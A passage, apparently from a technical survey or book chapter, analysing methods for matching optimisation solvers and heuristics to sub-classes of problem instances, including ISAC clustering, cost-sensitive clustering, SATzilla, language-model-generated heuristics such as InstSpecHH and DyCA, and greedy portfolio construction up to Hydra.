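The instances in a good cluster should scatter around a single centre, whereas a cluster that combines two groups tends to have two peaks along the line. Some clusters are too small for reliable tuning, so ISAC dissolves those below a minimum size, starting with the smallest, and moves their instances to the nearest remaining cluster. Kadioglu and colleagues set the minimum by hand, at 30 instances in two experiments and 100 in another.

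Next, a tuning program called GGA searches for a good configuration for each cluster. It also runs once on all training instances together to find a general-purpose configuration to fall back on. Kadioglu and colleagues tune on clusters because a configuration fitted to a single instance may not work on others.

For a new instance, ISAC computes the features, rescales them with the stored factors and finds the cluster with the closest centre. Each cluster has a distance limit, equal to the average distance of its training instances from the centre plus two standard deviations. ISAC uses the cluster's configuration if the instance is within this limit, and otherwise treats it as an outlier and uses the fallback configuration, as it did for about 9% of test instances.

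The main experiments covered four solvers. In set covering, the task is to find the lowest-cost collection of sets that together contain every item, and timing stopped once a solver came within 10% of the lowest possible cost. Entries are average seconds on test instances.

| Solver | Problem | Clusters | Default | One configuration for all | ISAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS | Set covering | 4 | 3.45 | 3.40 | 2.04 |
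| Hegel | Set covering | 4 | 3.15 | 1.95 | 1.92 |
| CPLEX | Mixed integer programming | 5 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| SAPS | SAT | 18 | 77.4 | 14.6 | 5.0 |

Tuning by cluster substantially helped three of the four solvers but made almost no difference to Hegel, for which a single configuration already worked well on everything. More than 95% of the formulas took under 15 seconds, so the SAPS figures depend on a few very slow ones. The geometric mean, which gives less weight to extremes, was 0.1 seconds for ISAC and 0.2 for the single configuration.

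The CPLEX and SAPS benchmarks also suited clustering, because Kadioglu and colleagues had assembled them from clearly different sources. Four of the five CPLEX clusters contained a single type of problem, and the SAT clusters separated all four types of formula before dividing them further. ISAC's clusters therefore largely matched labels that the researchers already had. Clusters are harder to find if instances vary gradually from one kind to another.

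### Clusters that ignore performance

The main objection to ISAC is that it clusters instances by their features alone, while a sub-class is meant to group instances that suit the same configuration. Xu and colleagues point out in *Hydra-MIP* that ISAC ignores how much each feature matters for running time, so adding uninformative features can change its results dramatically. They add that further training cannot repair a misleading clustering, because ISAC clusters the instances only once, before tuning.

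Irrelevant features can account for most of the distance between two instances. Suppose one feature determines which configuration is best, ten others are irrelevant, and all of them are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Two instances at opposite ends of the relevant feature differ by 2 on it, which adds 4 to the squared distance between them. Each irrelevant feature adds two thirds on average, so the ten together add about 6.7.

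Kadioglu and colleagues left performance out of their clustering for a practical reason. A predecessor, stochastic offline programming (Malitsky and Sellmann, 2009), adjusted its distances according to how much worse an instance did with another cluster's configuration. This worked when the goal was a better solution, because the loss could always be measured. When the goal was speed, most instances hit the time limit with another cluster's configuration, so the true loss remained unknown and the runs used a lot of computing time.

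There is only weak evidence that the objection matters in practice. Hydra-MIP used ISAC's training instances and compared its own portfolio with ISAC's six CPLEX configurations. Even an oracle choosing among the six took 1.67 times as long as Hydra's portfolio with a real selector, so the configurations were at fault. Better clusters might have produced better configurations, but Hydra also used a different tuning program and far more computing, with 25 two-day tuning runs in every round. The instances were also so easy that the CPLEX default needed less than 4 seconds on average.

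Later work addressed some of ISAC's weaknesses. *Feature Filtering for Instance-Specific Algorithm Configuration* (Kroer and Malitsky, 2011) deals with uninformative features. Ordinary methods for discarding features would require retuning for every set of features they try, so the paper proposes three new ways to evaluate feature sets. *A Survey of Methods for Automated Algorithm Configuration* (2022) describes EISAC, a version that can reassign the existing configurations to clusters as new instances arrive, so the first clustering is no longer final.

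*Fast instance-specific algorithm configuration with graph neural network* (2025) clusters training instances by features that directly affect the solver's performance but can take several minutes to compute. Computing these features for every new instance would be too slow, so they are used only in training, where a graph neural network learns to predict the cluster from a graph of the instance. The method therefore depends on how often the network predicts the right cluster.

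### Splitting by solver cost

Cost-sensitive hierarchical clustering takes the objection further and lets solver performance determine the clusters. Malitsky, Sabharwal and colleagues (2013), in *Algorithm Portfolios Based on Cost-Sensitive Hierarchical Clustering*, start with all training instances in one cluster S. Let m(i, c) be the cost of running solver c on instance i, for example its running time. If the whole cluster has to use one solver, the lowest total cost is

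cost(S) = min over c of Σ m(i, c), summed over all instances i in S

The method tries splitting the cluster into two parts, L and R, at different values of each feature and keeps the split with the lowest cost(L) + cost(R). It then splits each part the same way and stops when a part has fewer than about ten instances.

In the earlier example with solvers A, B and C, running A on all 100 instances takes 4,300 seconds. Separating sub-class Z from the rest lowers this to 2,500 seconds, since C solves Z in 200 and A solves the rest in 2,300. Separating X or Y first would only lower it to 3,100, so the method starts with Z. Separating X from Y then brings the total to 1,300. If some feature identifies the 10 instances of Y that suit A, one more split brings it to 1,000, which is the oracle's total. Splitting X into large and small instances would save nothing, because A is fastest on both, but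 g-means might well make that split if the sizes formed two distinct groups.

The splits are still made on features, so instances with identical feature values stay together however differently the solvers perform on them. But an irrelevant feature does little harm, because splitting on it rarely improves performance much.

A single clustering of this kind is unreliable, so Malitsky and colleagues built 800, each from a random 60% of the training instances. They had found that results were unstable with fewer than about 100. A new instance falls into one cluster in each clustering. The method ranks the solvers by their performance in each of these clusters and runs the one with the best average rank.

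They compared the result with SATzilla 2012 and with 3S, which uses the training instances nearest to the new one in feature space. All three used the same solvers and features. The figures are PAR10 scores in seconds, where lower is better, on formulas from the 2012 SAT Challenge.

| Formulas | 3S | SATzilla 2012 | Cost-sensitive clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 6,638 | 4,444 | 4,093 |
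| Handmade | 10,453 | 5,760 | 5,169 |
| Random | 2,004 | 1,165 | 870 |

Malitsky and colleagues caution that ten test splits are too few to show that these differences are statistically significant. Their conclusion that cost-sensitive clustering beat SATzilla on every benchmark is too strong, because SATzilla had the better PAR10 score on two of their five MaxSAT sets. Cost-sensitive clustering has a clearer advantage in training time. With 31 solvers, it trained in under 7 minutes per split, while SATzilla needed days of processor time because it trains a separate model for every pair of solvers.

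3S did poorly on two of the three categories, which fits the objection to feature distance that each uninformative feature distorts which instances count as near. But feature distance can work very well when the features suit the problem. On one MaxSAT set, 3S solved every instance and scored 132, compared with 421 for cost-sensitive clustering and 718 for SATzilla.

The two kinds of clustering can also work together. *MaxSAT by Improved Instance-Specific Algorithm Configuration* (2014) combines ISAC's tuning by cluster with a newer method for building a selector. The resulting solvers outperformed all existing ones on four versions of MaxSAT. A badly drawn cluster may still produce a mediocre configuration, but the selector now chooses the configuration for each new instance, instead of the clusters.

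### Predicting without explicit sub-classes

SATzilla's early versions predict each solver's running time for every formula separately and never draw up a list of sub-classes. The predictions still divide the formulas into regions, one for each solver. With one weighted-sum model per solver, A has the lower predicted time than B wherever

(w_A − w_B) · φ(x) < 0

where φ(x) is the list of features and their products for formula x, and w_A and w_B are the two solvers' weights. Two formulas with nearly the same features can fall on opposite sides of the boundary, and formulas that differ greatly can fall on the same side.

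Nobody draws these regions explicitly, so seeing them takes extra work. Instance space analysis compresses the features into two dimensions so that researchers can plot the instances and see where each algorithm does well or badly. The region where an algorithm does well is called its footprint, and the footprint's size measures how widely the algorithm is useful. *Comparative algorithm performance evaluation and prediction for the maximum clique problem* (2025) applies this method to the problem of finding the largest fully connected group in a network.

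*LLAMA* (Kotthoff, 2013), a manual for a software toolkit, compares clustering with methods that don't use explicit clusters, on the same 2,433 SAT formulas and 19 solvers. The last column is calculated from the PAR10 scores.

| Method | PAR10 | Formulas solved | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision tree that names the best solver | 5,834 | 2,043 | 1.05 |
| One decision tree per pair of solvers | 5,842 | 2,041 | 1.05 |
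| Best single solver | 5,780 | 2,048 | 1 |
| Clustering, with the best solver for each cluster | 5,737 | 2,050 | 0.96 |
| One running-time model per solver | 5,613 | 2,058 | 0.85 |
| Oracle | 4,645 | 2,124 | 0 |

Predicting running times did best here, even though the model's predictions for the formula Kotthoff prints are all negative, which is impossible for a running time. The predictions still ranked the solvers well enough to choose between them. These were basic learning methods without tuning, and Kotthoff notes that the scores change slightly with each random division of the data, so the comparison is weak evidence about which approach is best in general. It does show that simple clustering can be barely better than using the best single solver.

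Explicit sub-classes have an advantage over per-instance prediction when the specialists don't exist yet. A tuning program needs a set of instances to work on, and each cluster or label supplies one. Per-instance prediction needs solvers that have already run on the training instances.

### What a known category is worth

The SATzilla experiments of 2008 compared choosing a solver when the problem's category is known with choosing one when the category has to be predicted. Xu and colleagues built a version of SATzilla07+ for each competition category, with its own solvers and pre-solvers. They compared these with a general version trained on all three categories, which has six models per solver, one for each combination of category and satisfiability. In the general version, a classifier uses the problem's features to estimate how much weight each model should get.

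| Test formulas | Version for that category | General version |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 84 s, 97.8% solved | 113 s, 95.8% solved |
| Handmade | 131 s, 95.6% solved | 215 s, 88.0% solved |
| Industrial | 233 s, 93.1% solved | 239 s, 92.7% solved |

The general version did almost as well on industrial formulas, somewhat worse on random ones and much worse on handmade ones. The industrial results were close partly because both versions ran the same backup solver, Eureka, when features took too long to compute, which happened for 29% of the industrial formulas that remained after pre-solving.

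Xu and colleagues attribute the handmade result partly to the classifier, which mostly had trouble predicting satisfiability. Of the formulas it labelled handmade and satisfiable, 95% were handmade but only 57% were satisfiable. These errors can't fully explain the result, because the version for handmade formulas also has to guess satisfiability. The choice of solvers probably contributed. The general version's portfolio doesn't include a solver called TTS, to which the handmade version sent 11.5% of the formulas left after pre-solving. TTS solved 92% of them.

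On a mixture of all three categories, the general version averaged 172 seconds and solved 92.9%. A version trained on the same mixture, with models for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas but not for the categories, averaged 194 seconds and solved 91.1%. Dividing by category therefore saved an average of 22 seconds when the program had to recognise the category itself.

If a perfect category label needed no computation, the average time would be roughly 129 seconds, 65 less than for the version without category models. This estimate weights the three category-specific times by each category's share of the whole collection of formulas. (The same weights give 170 seconds for the general version, close to the measured 172.) Only about a third of the benefit of dividing by category remained when the program had to work out the category from the features, so the benefit of a partition depends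 on how well a program can tell which part a new instance belongs to.

How accurate this recognition has to be depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose the right specialist takes s seconds, the wrong one w seconds and a general solver g seconds. If a selector picks the right specialist with probability q, specialists save time on average when

q > (w − g) / (w − s)

If the right specialist takes 10 seconds, the generalist 43 and the wrong specialist 100, the selector has to choose correctly more than 63% of the time to beat the generalist on average. If the wrong specialist fails to finish and is counted as taking 1,000 seconds, the selector has to choose correctly nearly 97% of the time.

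## Designing a separate heuristic for each sub-class

ISAC gives each cluster its own settings for an existing solver. A language model can instead write a new heuristic for each sub-class, which would otherwise require a human expert each time. In *LLM-Driven Instance-Specific Heuristic Generation and Selection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this for thousands of sub-classes of two problems, using a method they call InstSpecHH.

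### Two problems and a baseline

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must be permanently placed in a bin before the next one appears. All bins have the same capacity, and the goal is to use as few as possible. The classic heuristic, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it.

In capacitated vehicle routing, identical vehicles leave a depot, serve customers with known demands and return. The total demand on a route cannot exceed the vehicle's capacity, and the goal is to minimize the total distance. A simple heuristic builds the routes one stop at a time, always driving to the unvisited customer with the highest score.

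In both problems, the heuristic is essentially a function that scores bins or customers. A language model can write this function as a short piece of Python, and the rest of the program stays the same.

The baseline is EoH, which Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evolution of Heuristics*. EoH evolves a single heuristic for a whole problem class. It keeps a population of heuristics, each with a description in plain language, the code and a score on a set of training instances. In every round it sends the language model some of the current heuristics with one of five requests:

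- write a heuristic that differs from these as much as possible
- write a new one based on an idea they share
- improve this one
- change its parameters
- remove its redundant parts

EoH tests the new heuristics, keeps the best and starts the next round. In the bin-packing experiment, 20 rounds with a population of 20 took 2,000 queries. The training set was five sequences of 5,000 items, with sizes drawn from a skewed Weibull distribution. On new sequences of this kind, the evolved heuristic used 0.80% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 4.08% for best fit. FunSearch, an earlier method from Google DeepMind, also reached 0.80%, but with about a million queries.

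That success did not carry over to a more varied problem class. Zhang and colleagues tested a heuristic from EoH on 94,500 bin-packing instances with many combinations of features. It used 1,383.7 bins on average, compared with 1,383.8 for best fit. Most of what EoH evolved for this class followed the same logic as best fit.

### One heuristic per cell

InstSpecHH divides the class into a grid based on five features of each problem. Each cell is one combination of feature values and serves as a sub-class.

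| Bin packing | Values | Vehicle routing | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 10, from 500 to 5,000 | Number of customers | 5, from 200 to 1,000 |
| Bin capacity | 10, from 50 to 500 | Vehicle capacity | 5, from 50 to 150 |
| Average item size as a share of capacity | 5, from 0.3 to 0.7 | Average demand as a share of capacity | 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 |
| Distribution of item sizes | uniform, normal or Weibull | Distribution of demands | uniform, normal or Weibull |
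| Order of arrival | random, increasing or decreasing size | Customer locations | uniform, normal or grid |

This makes 10 × 10 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 4,500 cells for bin packing and 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 675 for routing. (The abstract gives 365 for routing, but the experiments cover 675.) Zhang and colleagues used about 70% of the cells for design (3,150 for bin packing and 472 for routing) and held back the rest to test the method on unseen sub-classes. Every design cell has 30 training instances and 30 test instances.

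InstSpecHH then runs EoH's procedure separately in each design cell, with a population of 10 and at most 800 queries, to produce one heuristic per cell. The prompt describes the cell in words, for example that items arrive in increasing order of size.

Many of these searches get stuck on a mediocre heuristic that small changes do not improve. InstSpecHH therefore adds a step that needs no further queries. For each cell it finds the 20 nearest cells, runs their heuristics on the cell's own training instances and keeps whichever does best. Zhang and colleagues tried between 2 and 20 neighbours and found that more always helped, though the improvement had nearly stopped by 20.

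A new instance may fall into a cell for which no heuristic exists. InstSpecHH rescales the instance's features, as ISAC does, and measures its distance to every design cell. The simplest rule is to use the nearest cell's heuristic. A language model can instead choose among the heuristics of the three nearest cells in bin packing or the two nearest in routing. It receives a description of the instance, each candidate's code, an explanation of the code, and the features on which the candidate's cell and the instance agree or differ. A third option is a small neural network classifier that picks a heuristic directly from the features.

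### Results on the design cells

The table gives the average gap on new instances from the design cells, as a percentage above a reference value, so lower is better.

| | Bin packing | Vehicle routing |
|---|---|---|
| One heuristic for the whole class (EoH) | 10.93% | 5.11% |
| One heuristic per cell | 7.01% | 7.72% |
| One per cell, after borrowing from neighbours | 4.67% | 4.45% |

In routing, division alone made the results 2.6 points worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to searches that got stuck. Another possible cause is that the specialists came from a weaker language model. To save money, InstSpecHH used a model with 14 billion parameters, whereas EoH used the much larger DeepSeek-V3.

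Borrowing improved the routing results, but it also weakens the case for designing a separate heuristic for each cell. Heuristics designed for other sub-classes beat the cell's own often enough to cut the average gap from 7.72% to 4.45%. Part of this improvement may be luck in the search. If the 20 heuristics suit the cell equally well on average and their gaps are normally distributed, the best of the 20 is expected to lie about 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so a standard deviation of 1.75 points would account for the whole improvement. Running EoH 20 times on the entire class and keeping the best result would benefit from luck in the same way, but the comparison gave EoH only 800 queries.

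In bin packing, nearly all of InstSpecHH's gain over best fit seems to come from the cells where items arrive in increasing order of size. Its lead averaged 16.61 points in those cells and 5.83 points across all cells. The increasing-order cells are about a third of the total, so they contribute roughly 5.5 of the 5.83 points. In the other two thirds, the lead averages only about 0.4 points.

The order in which items arrive affects how many bins best fit needs. Suppose bins have capacity 10 and items of size 3, 3, 3, 7, 7, 7 arrive in that order. Best fit puts the three small items into one bin and then needs a new bin for each large item, so it uses four bins. A heuristic designed for inputs whose large items come later puts each small item in its own bin and then adds a 7 to each, so it uses three. If the large items come first, best fit also uses only three.

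An online heuristic normally has no information about whether large items are coming. InstSpecHH, however, requires the order of arrival, the number of items and their average size before the first item is packed. That is reasonable for a warehouse that always handles small parcels first, but not where the sequence is unpredictable. EoH's scoring function does not receive the order of arrival, so the comparison combines the benefit of specialising with the benefit of knowing something about the future. Two heuristics, one for increasing order and one for everything else, might capture most of the gain from using 3,150 heuristics.

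### Unseen cells

For bin-packing cells that had no heuristic of their own, Zhang and colleagues compared four ways to choose one.

| How InstSpecHH chooses | Average gap |
|---|---|
| At random among the three nearest | 4.95% |
| The nearest | 4.88% |
| A language model, among the three nearest | 4.78% |
| The classifier | 4.62% |

The best method is only 0.33 points better than a random pick from the right neighbourhood. On these instances, EoH's single heuristic needed 1,343.1 bins, a random choice among the three nearest heuristics needed 1,266.3, and the language model's choice needed 1,264.8. Choosing from roughly the right part of the grid therefore saved about 77 bins, and the language model saved another 1.5. In routing, the three methods that Zhang and colleagues first compared (random, nearest and language model) all gave average distances between 384.3 and 384.5, and repeated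 runs varied by about 0.1.

A selector can add little when its candidates are nearly interchangeable. Giving the language model more candidates helped at first and then hurt, because the additional ones came from less similar cells. The classifier's performance varied less. No selector did as well as the best candidate for each sub-class.

This test is also fairly easy, because the unseen cells belong to the same grid as the design cells and usually have several of them nearby. It shows that InstSpecHH can handle unseen cells within its grid, but not that it can handle a distribution or size outside it.

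### Equal budgets

InstSpecHH could use up to 3,150 × 800 = 2.52 million queries for bin packing and about 378,000 for routing, while EoH had 800. InstSpecHH's smaller language model partly offsets this advantage, but nobody has measured by how much. In a test on 25 bin-packing cells, heuristics from models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters used 1,182.8, 1,130.2 and 1,127.3 bins, so going from 7 to 14 billion parameters helped very little. However, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleEvol*, compared ten models on three optimisation problems and found that more capable models produced better heuristics, especially in systems that leave most of the search to the model.

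No experiment has given a single heuristic 2.5 million queries, but more queries alone would probably not help much. In single runs on five bin-packing instances, Zhang and colleagues measured the theoretical minimum number of bins as a percentage of the bins used. EoH rose from 96.08% to 96.96% with 800 queries and 97.23% with 2,000. How the queries are used matters more. Liu and colleagues found that EoH with 2,000 queries ended 0.66% above the minimum on average, compared with 2.44% for 10,000 unguided requests to the same model.

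Methods for designing a single heuristic have also improved since EoH. *PathWise* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) uses several cooperating language-model agents that record how each heuristic came about. On the travelling salesman problem and on routing, it did better with 500 evaluations than older methods with 1,000. InstSpecHH's lead over EoH in routing is only 0.66 points, so a stronger single heuristic could erase it.

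The remaining possibility is a small set of heuristics, which Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested with equal budgets in *Beyond Average Performance*. They gave every method 2,000 queries to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and 240 training instances per problem from at least three distributions. InstSpecHH did not have to define sub-classes, because they supplied the distribution each instance came from. The other methods are EoH-S, which evolves a set of ten heuristics together without sub-classes, and DyCA, their own method. The gaps are averages over three runs, measured against a strong solver for the two routing problems and against the theoretical minimum for bin packing.

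| Method | Vehicle routing | Travelling salesman | Bin packing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EoH, one heuristic | 21.1% | 13.5% | 2.78% |
| InstSpecHH, with true labels | 16.2% | 7.8% | 2.36% |
| EoH-S | 14.9% | 8.2% | 2.33% |
| DyCA | 13.6% | 7.4% | 2.27% |

Several heuristics clearly beat one at the same design budget. But EoH-S does about as well as InstSpecHH without dividing the problem class, which suggests that most of InstSpecHH's advantage here comes from having several heuristics rather than from the sub-classes.

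The table also favours the last three methods, because EoH is scored on one heuristic, while each of the others is scored as if an oracle picked its best heuristic for every instance. This is realistic for vehicle routing and the travelling salesman problem, since a user can build a solution with each of ten fast heuristics and keep the shortest. In online bin packing, each item must go into a bin before the next one arrives, so a user would have to choose one heuristic in advance and would lose some of the advantage.

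DyCA gets a better division by using the performance of heuristics on each training instance instead of the instance's features. During the search, it records each instance's results under a few of the evolved heuristics, chosen so that together they distinguish as many instances as possible, and clusters instances with similar results. It repeats the clustering after every 100 queries, then directs more queries to the clusters that are making little progress. In bin packing, the clusters largely matched the distributions of item sizes, which DyCA was not given.

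To check whether the clusters mattered, Hu and colleagues changed one part of DyCA at a time on the vehicle-routing problem.

| Version of DyCA | Average gap |
|---|---|
| No clusters | 15.30% |
| Four random clusters | 14.95% |
| Equal share of queries for each cluster | 14.59% |
| Clusters from the true distributions | 13.66% |
| Full method | 13.61% |

Good clusters lowered the gap by about 1.7 points, while random ones lowered it by 0.35, which is well within the variation between runs. Sub-classes therefore help when they follow real differences between instances, though much less than moving from one heuristic to several. Giving each cluster the same number of queries, as InstSpecHH does, raised the gap by about a point.

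DyCA has two drawbacks. The results have to be repeatable, so Hu and colleagues advise against clustering by running time, which changes with the load on the machine. A new instance has no results yet, so to place it in a cluster, a user must either run several heuristics on it or train a selector on ordinary features.

A grid does not have to multiply the design work either. *MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) also keeps one specialist for each cell of a feature grid, but the whole grid shares a budget of 300 heuristics. MOSAIC tests each new heuristic on a neighbourhood of at least 64 cells and makes it the specialist in every cell where it does better than the current one. InstSpecHH borrows from neighbours once, at the end, whereas MOSAIC shares heuristics between cells during the search. It also generates new instances on which two heuristics differ as much as possible, which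 fills cells that the original training set left empty.

On the travelling salesman problem, a version of MOSAIC with an ordinary population of 20 instead of the grid had an average gap of 13.12%, against 9.57% for the full method. That version also lacked the local tests and notes that MOSAIC stores for each region, so the difference cannot be attributed to the grid alone. For 50 cities, running the full method's best three heuristics and keeping the shortest tour gave a gap of 8.62%. Running the best five reduced the gap to 7.78%, and running the entire collection reduced it to 6.10%.

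In another experiment, four heuristics did nearly as well as 18. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) reports a search that produced 18 heuristics. On 81 test cases, the best single heuristic scored 60.9, and an oracle that picked the best of the 18 for each case scored 65.1, where higher is better. An oracle limited to four heuristics achieved 90% of that improvement. When the four were chosen on half of the cases and scored on the other half, they reached 64.7, compared with 60.6 for the best single heuristic. The four still require an oracle to choose among them, or a trial of all four, for each case. Even so, results like this make 3,150 separate designs look excessive, and so many specialists also risk overfitting their training data.

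### Recovering the cost of design

Designing heuristics costs a lot once, and using them costs little each time. Zhang and colleagues write the total time for n instances as

total time = offline time + n × online time

They compare InstSpecHH with running EoH afresh for every instance. Let D be the time to design one heuristic, N the number of design cells and t the time to select a heuristic for a new instance. Designing per instance takes nD, and InstSpecHH takes ND + nt. InstSpecHH is faster once

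n > N / (1 − t/D)

Since selecting takes seconds and designing takes hours, t/D is almost zero and the threshold is almost exactly N. Zhang and colleagues' thresholds are about 3,152 instances for bin packing, which has 3,150 design cells, and about 473 for routing, which has 472. The break-even point is therefore about one instance per cell, as it would be for any division, so it reflects only the number of heuristics designed.

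The more useful comparison is with a single heuristic for the whole class, which is cheaper both to design and to use. InstSpecHH never catches up with it on time, so the better solutions have to justify the expense. If each instance improves by g units and a unit is worth v hours of computing, InstSpecHH pays when

n × g × v > (N − 1) × D

Zhang and colleagues measured 2.85 hours for an EoH run of 800 queries with DeepSeek-V3. At that speed, the additional designs for bin packing would take about 9,000 hours, though the smaller model may be faster and the runs can go in parallel. InstSpecHH saved 79 bins per instance, so with one instance per cell, each saved bin takes a little over two minutes of computing. With 10,000 instances in total, it takes about 41 seconds, which is well worth it if the bins are shipping containers.

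The approach is less attractive for routing. InstSpecHH shortened the average distance from 405.1 to 401.0, or about 1%, but took roughly 1,340 additional hours, which is about eight minutes for each of the 10,000 instances. A solver that keeps improving its routes could use those eight minutes instead, and anyone choosing between the two would have to check which shortens the routes more.

InstSpecHH designs heuristics for the entire grid in advance, although a real user may need only a small part of it. If all the instances came from 50 cells, designing each cell's heuristic when its first instance arrives would take about 143 hours instead of 9,000. But a cell would then have few neighbours with heuristics to borrow, and without borrowing, InstSpecHH did worse in routing than a single heuristic for all instances.

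## Building solvers that complement one another

ISAC and InstSpecHH both fix the sub-classes first and then produce a specialist for each. A designer can instead start with one good solver and add others one at a time, choosing each for how much it improves the whole set. Each solver's sub-class is then the instances it solves better than the others do, so nobody has to define sub-classes in advance.

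### Portfolios and correlation

The idea of a portfolio comes from finance, where holding several assets that rarely fall together lowers an investor's risk. Huberman, Lukose and Hogg (1997), in *An Economics Approach to Hard Computational Problems*, applied this reasoning to programs whose running times are hard to predict. Their portfolio runs several solvers at once and stops when the first one finishes. Kerschke and colleagues would reserve the word "portfolio" for this arrangement, but many authors also use it for a set of solvers from which a selector picks.

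A portfolio gains more when its solvers are slow on different instances, which their average running times do not reveal. Suppose two solvers each need 1 second on half of the instances and 99 seconds on the other half, and so average 50 seconds. If they are slow on the same instances, an oracle that always picks the faster solver still averages 50 seconds. If their slow instances are unrelated, both are slow on a quarter of all instances, and the oracle averages 25.5 seconds. If each is fast exactly where the other is slow, the oracle averages 1 second. Wu and van Beek (2007), in *On Portfolios for Backtracking Search in the Presence of Deadlines*, criticise an earlier design method because it used only each solver's overall distribution of running times. That method would build the same portfolio in the first two cases.

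Two runs of the same randomised solver can complement each other because they make different random choices. Huberman and Lukose tested this on graph colouring, the task of colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. In the patent *Method and system for efficiently allocating resources for solving computationally hard problems*, they report letting two runs of the same program share a processor, with one run getting only 1.3% of the time. On twenty random graphs, this made the search 22% faster on average and reduced its risk, measured by the standard deviation of the running time, by 10%.

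Gomes and Selman (1997), in *Algorithm Portfolio Design*, found that a mixture of solvers is not always the best portfolio. They compared four variants of one search program on the problem of completing a partly filled square grid so that every symbol occurs once in each row and column. On empty 20 × 20 grids, one variant was the most likely to finish very quickly, and another did better on longer searches. They calculated the expected search effort for every mix of these two. With two processors, two copies of the second variant were best. With five, a mix had the lowest expected effort among the portfolios they singled out, at slightly higher risk. With twenty, the best choice was twenty copies of the first variant, because at least one copy was likely to finish early.

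### No free lunch

A small case illustrates Wolpert and Macready's no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose a problem has three candidate solutions, each of which either works or doesn't, so there are eight possible problems. Whatever order a program checks the candidates in, it succeeds on the first check in four of the eight, on the second in two and on the third in one, and the remaining problem has no solution. No order is better than another on average, even if the program adapts its order to what it has found so far. The theorem extends this to every finite search problem, as long as the average weights all possible problems equally.

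Real instances have short descriptions, so they make up only a tiny part of that collection and the theorem does not apply to them. One solver can be best across such a restricted collection. For example, Gomes and Selman found that when 20% of the grid's cells were filled in, one of their four variants was ahead of the others over the whole range of running times, so mixing in another variant offered no benefit.

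Creating solvers that differ in a useful way also takes effort. Wu and van Beek note that weakening or changing the rule a search uses to pick its next variable sometimes produces a solver that is worse on nearly every instance, especially if experts have already refined the rule. They instead varied how much reasoning the program does at each step.

### What a solver adds to a set

The marginal contribution of a solver s to a set S is the amount by which it lowers the oracle's average:

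contribution of s to S = oracle(S) − oracle(S with s)

In the earlier example, solver A averages 43 seconds alone, B 46 and C 82.

| Set | Oracle's average (s) |
|---|---|
| A | 43 |
| A and B | 28 |
| A and C | 25 |
| B and C | 28 |
| A, B and C | 10 |

C is by far the worst solver alone but the best partner for A. It saves 90 seconds on each of the 20 instances of sub-class Z, which lowers the average by 18 seconds, and it does no harm elsewhere because the oracle never selects it there. B saves 75 seconds on each of 20 instances, which lowers the average by 15 seconds. A copy of A that takes one second longer on every instance would average 44 seconds, better than B or C, but adding it to A would not lower the average.

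*Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios* (2016) points out a weakness of marginal contribution. If the set contains C and an exact copy of C, removing either one changes nothing, so each has a marginal contribution of zero, although removing both would add 18 seconds. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, averages a solver's contribution over all the orders in which the solvers could be added to the set. C saves 18 seconds in the half of the orders where it comes before its copy and nothing in the other half, so each copy has a Shapley value of 9 seconds.

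### Why greedy construction works

Finding the best set of a given size is NP-hard, so the usual shortcut is a greedy algorithm that starts with the best single solver and repeatedly adds the one with the largest marginal contribution. In the example, it picks A, then C, then B.

Greedy construction works well because a new solver's contribution never grows as the set it joins gets larger, a property called submodularity. On a single instance, a new solver saves the difference between its time and the best time so far, or nothing if it is slower. Adding other solvers first can only lower that best time, so the saving cannot grow, and neither can its average over all instances. For example, A lowers the average time by 57 seconds when it joins C alone, but by only 18 when it joins B and C, because B already handles sub-class X fairly well.

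Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher worked out the consequence in 1978. Let the gain G(S) be the oracle's improvement over having no solver, in which case every instance counts as taking the full 100-second limit. Let O be the best possible set of k solvers and S the set the greedy method has built so far.

1. Adding all of O to S would bring the gain to at least G(O).
2. Because contributions shrink, the k solvers in O, each added to S separately, contribute at least G(O) − G(S) in total.
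3. At least one of them therefore contributes 1/k of that distance or more, and the greedy method picks a solver at least as good.

Each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining distance, so after k steps at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original distance is left. This fraction is always less than 1/e, or about 37%, so the greedy set achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain.

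This guarantee is fairly weak. For three solvers the bound is 70%. In the example, this guarantees only an average below 37 seconds, but the greedy method reaches the optimum of 10. The guarantee also assumes that each step finds the best available addition. If each step found an addition only half as good, the same argument would guarantee 39%.

Most importantly, the guarantee assumes perfect selection. Adding a solver never slows an oracle, which always picks the best solver for each input, but it can slow a real selector such as SATzilla, which sometimes picks the wrong one. In *Evaluating Component Solver Contributions to Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selectors*, Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2012) therefore judge a solver by how much it contributes to a SATzilla portfolio, taking the selector's mistakes into account.

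### Hydra: tuning against the current portfolio

The discussion so far has assumed that the candidate solvers already exist. In *Boosting as a Metaphor for Algorithm Design* (2003), Leyton-Brown, Nudelman and colleagues proposed designing new solvers for the instances on which the current portfolio spends most of its time. They wanted to generate a harder set of such instances and look for the solver with the best average performance on that set.

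Leyton-Brown later helped show why this can fail. *Hydra* (Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2010) gives an example with two equally common kinds of hard instance, here called red and blue. The current portfolio takes 20 seconds to solve an instance of either kind.

| Candidate | Red (s) | Blue (s) | Average alone (s) | Average with the portfolio (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red specialist | 0.1 | 100 | 50.05 | 10.05 |
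| Blue specialist | 100 | 0.1 | 50.05 | 10.05 |
| Generalist | 25 | 25 | 25 | 20 |

The generalist has the best average runtime among the candidates, but it is slower than the existing portfolio on every instance. Adding it does not improve the portfolio, so the next round of the search uses the same hard instances and produces another generalist.

Hydra avoids this by changing the score that the tuning program optimises. On each instance, a candidate receives its own time or the portfolio's, whichever is better, as in the last column. A specialist then pays no penalty for instances that it would never have to solve. The procedure is:

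1. Tune a solver with adjustable parameters for the best average on all training instances.
2. Tune it again with the new score, which gives a second configuration.
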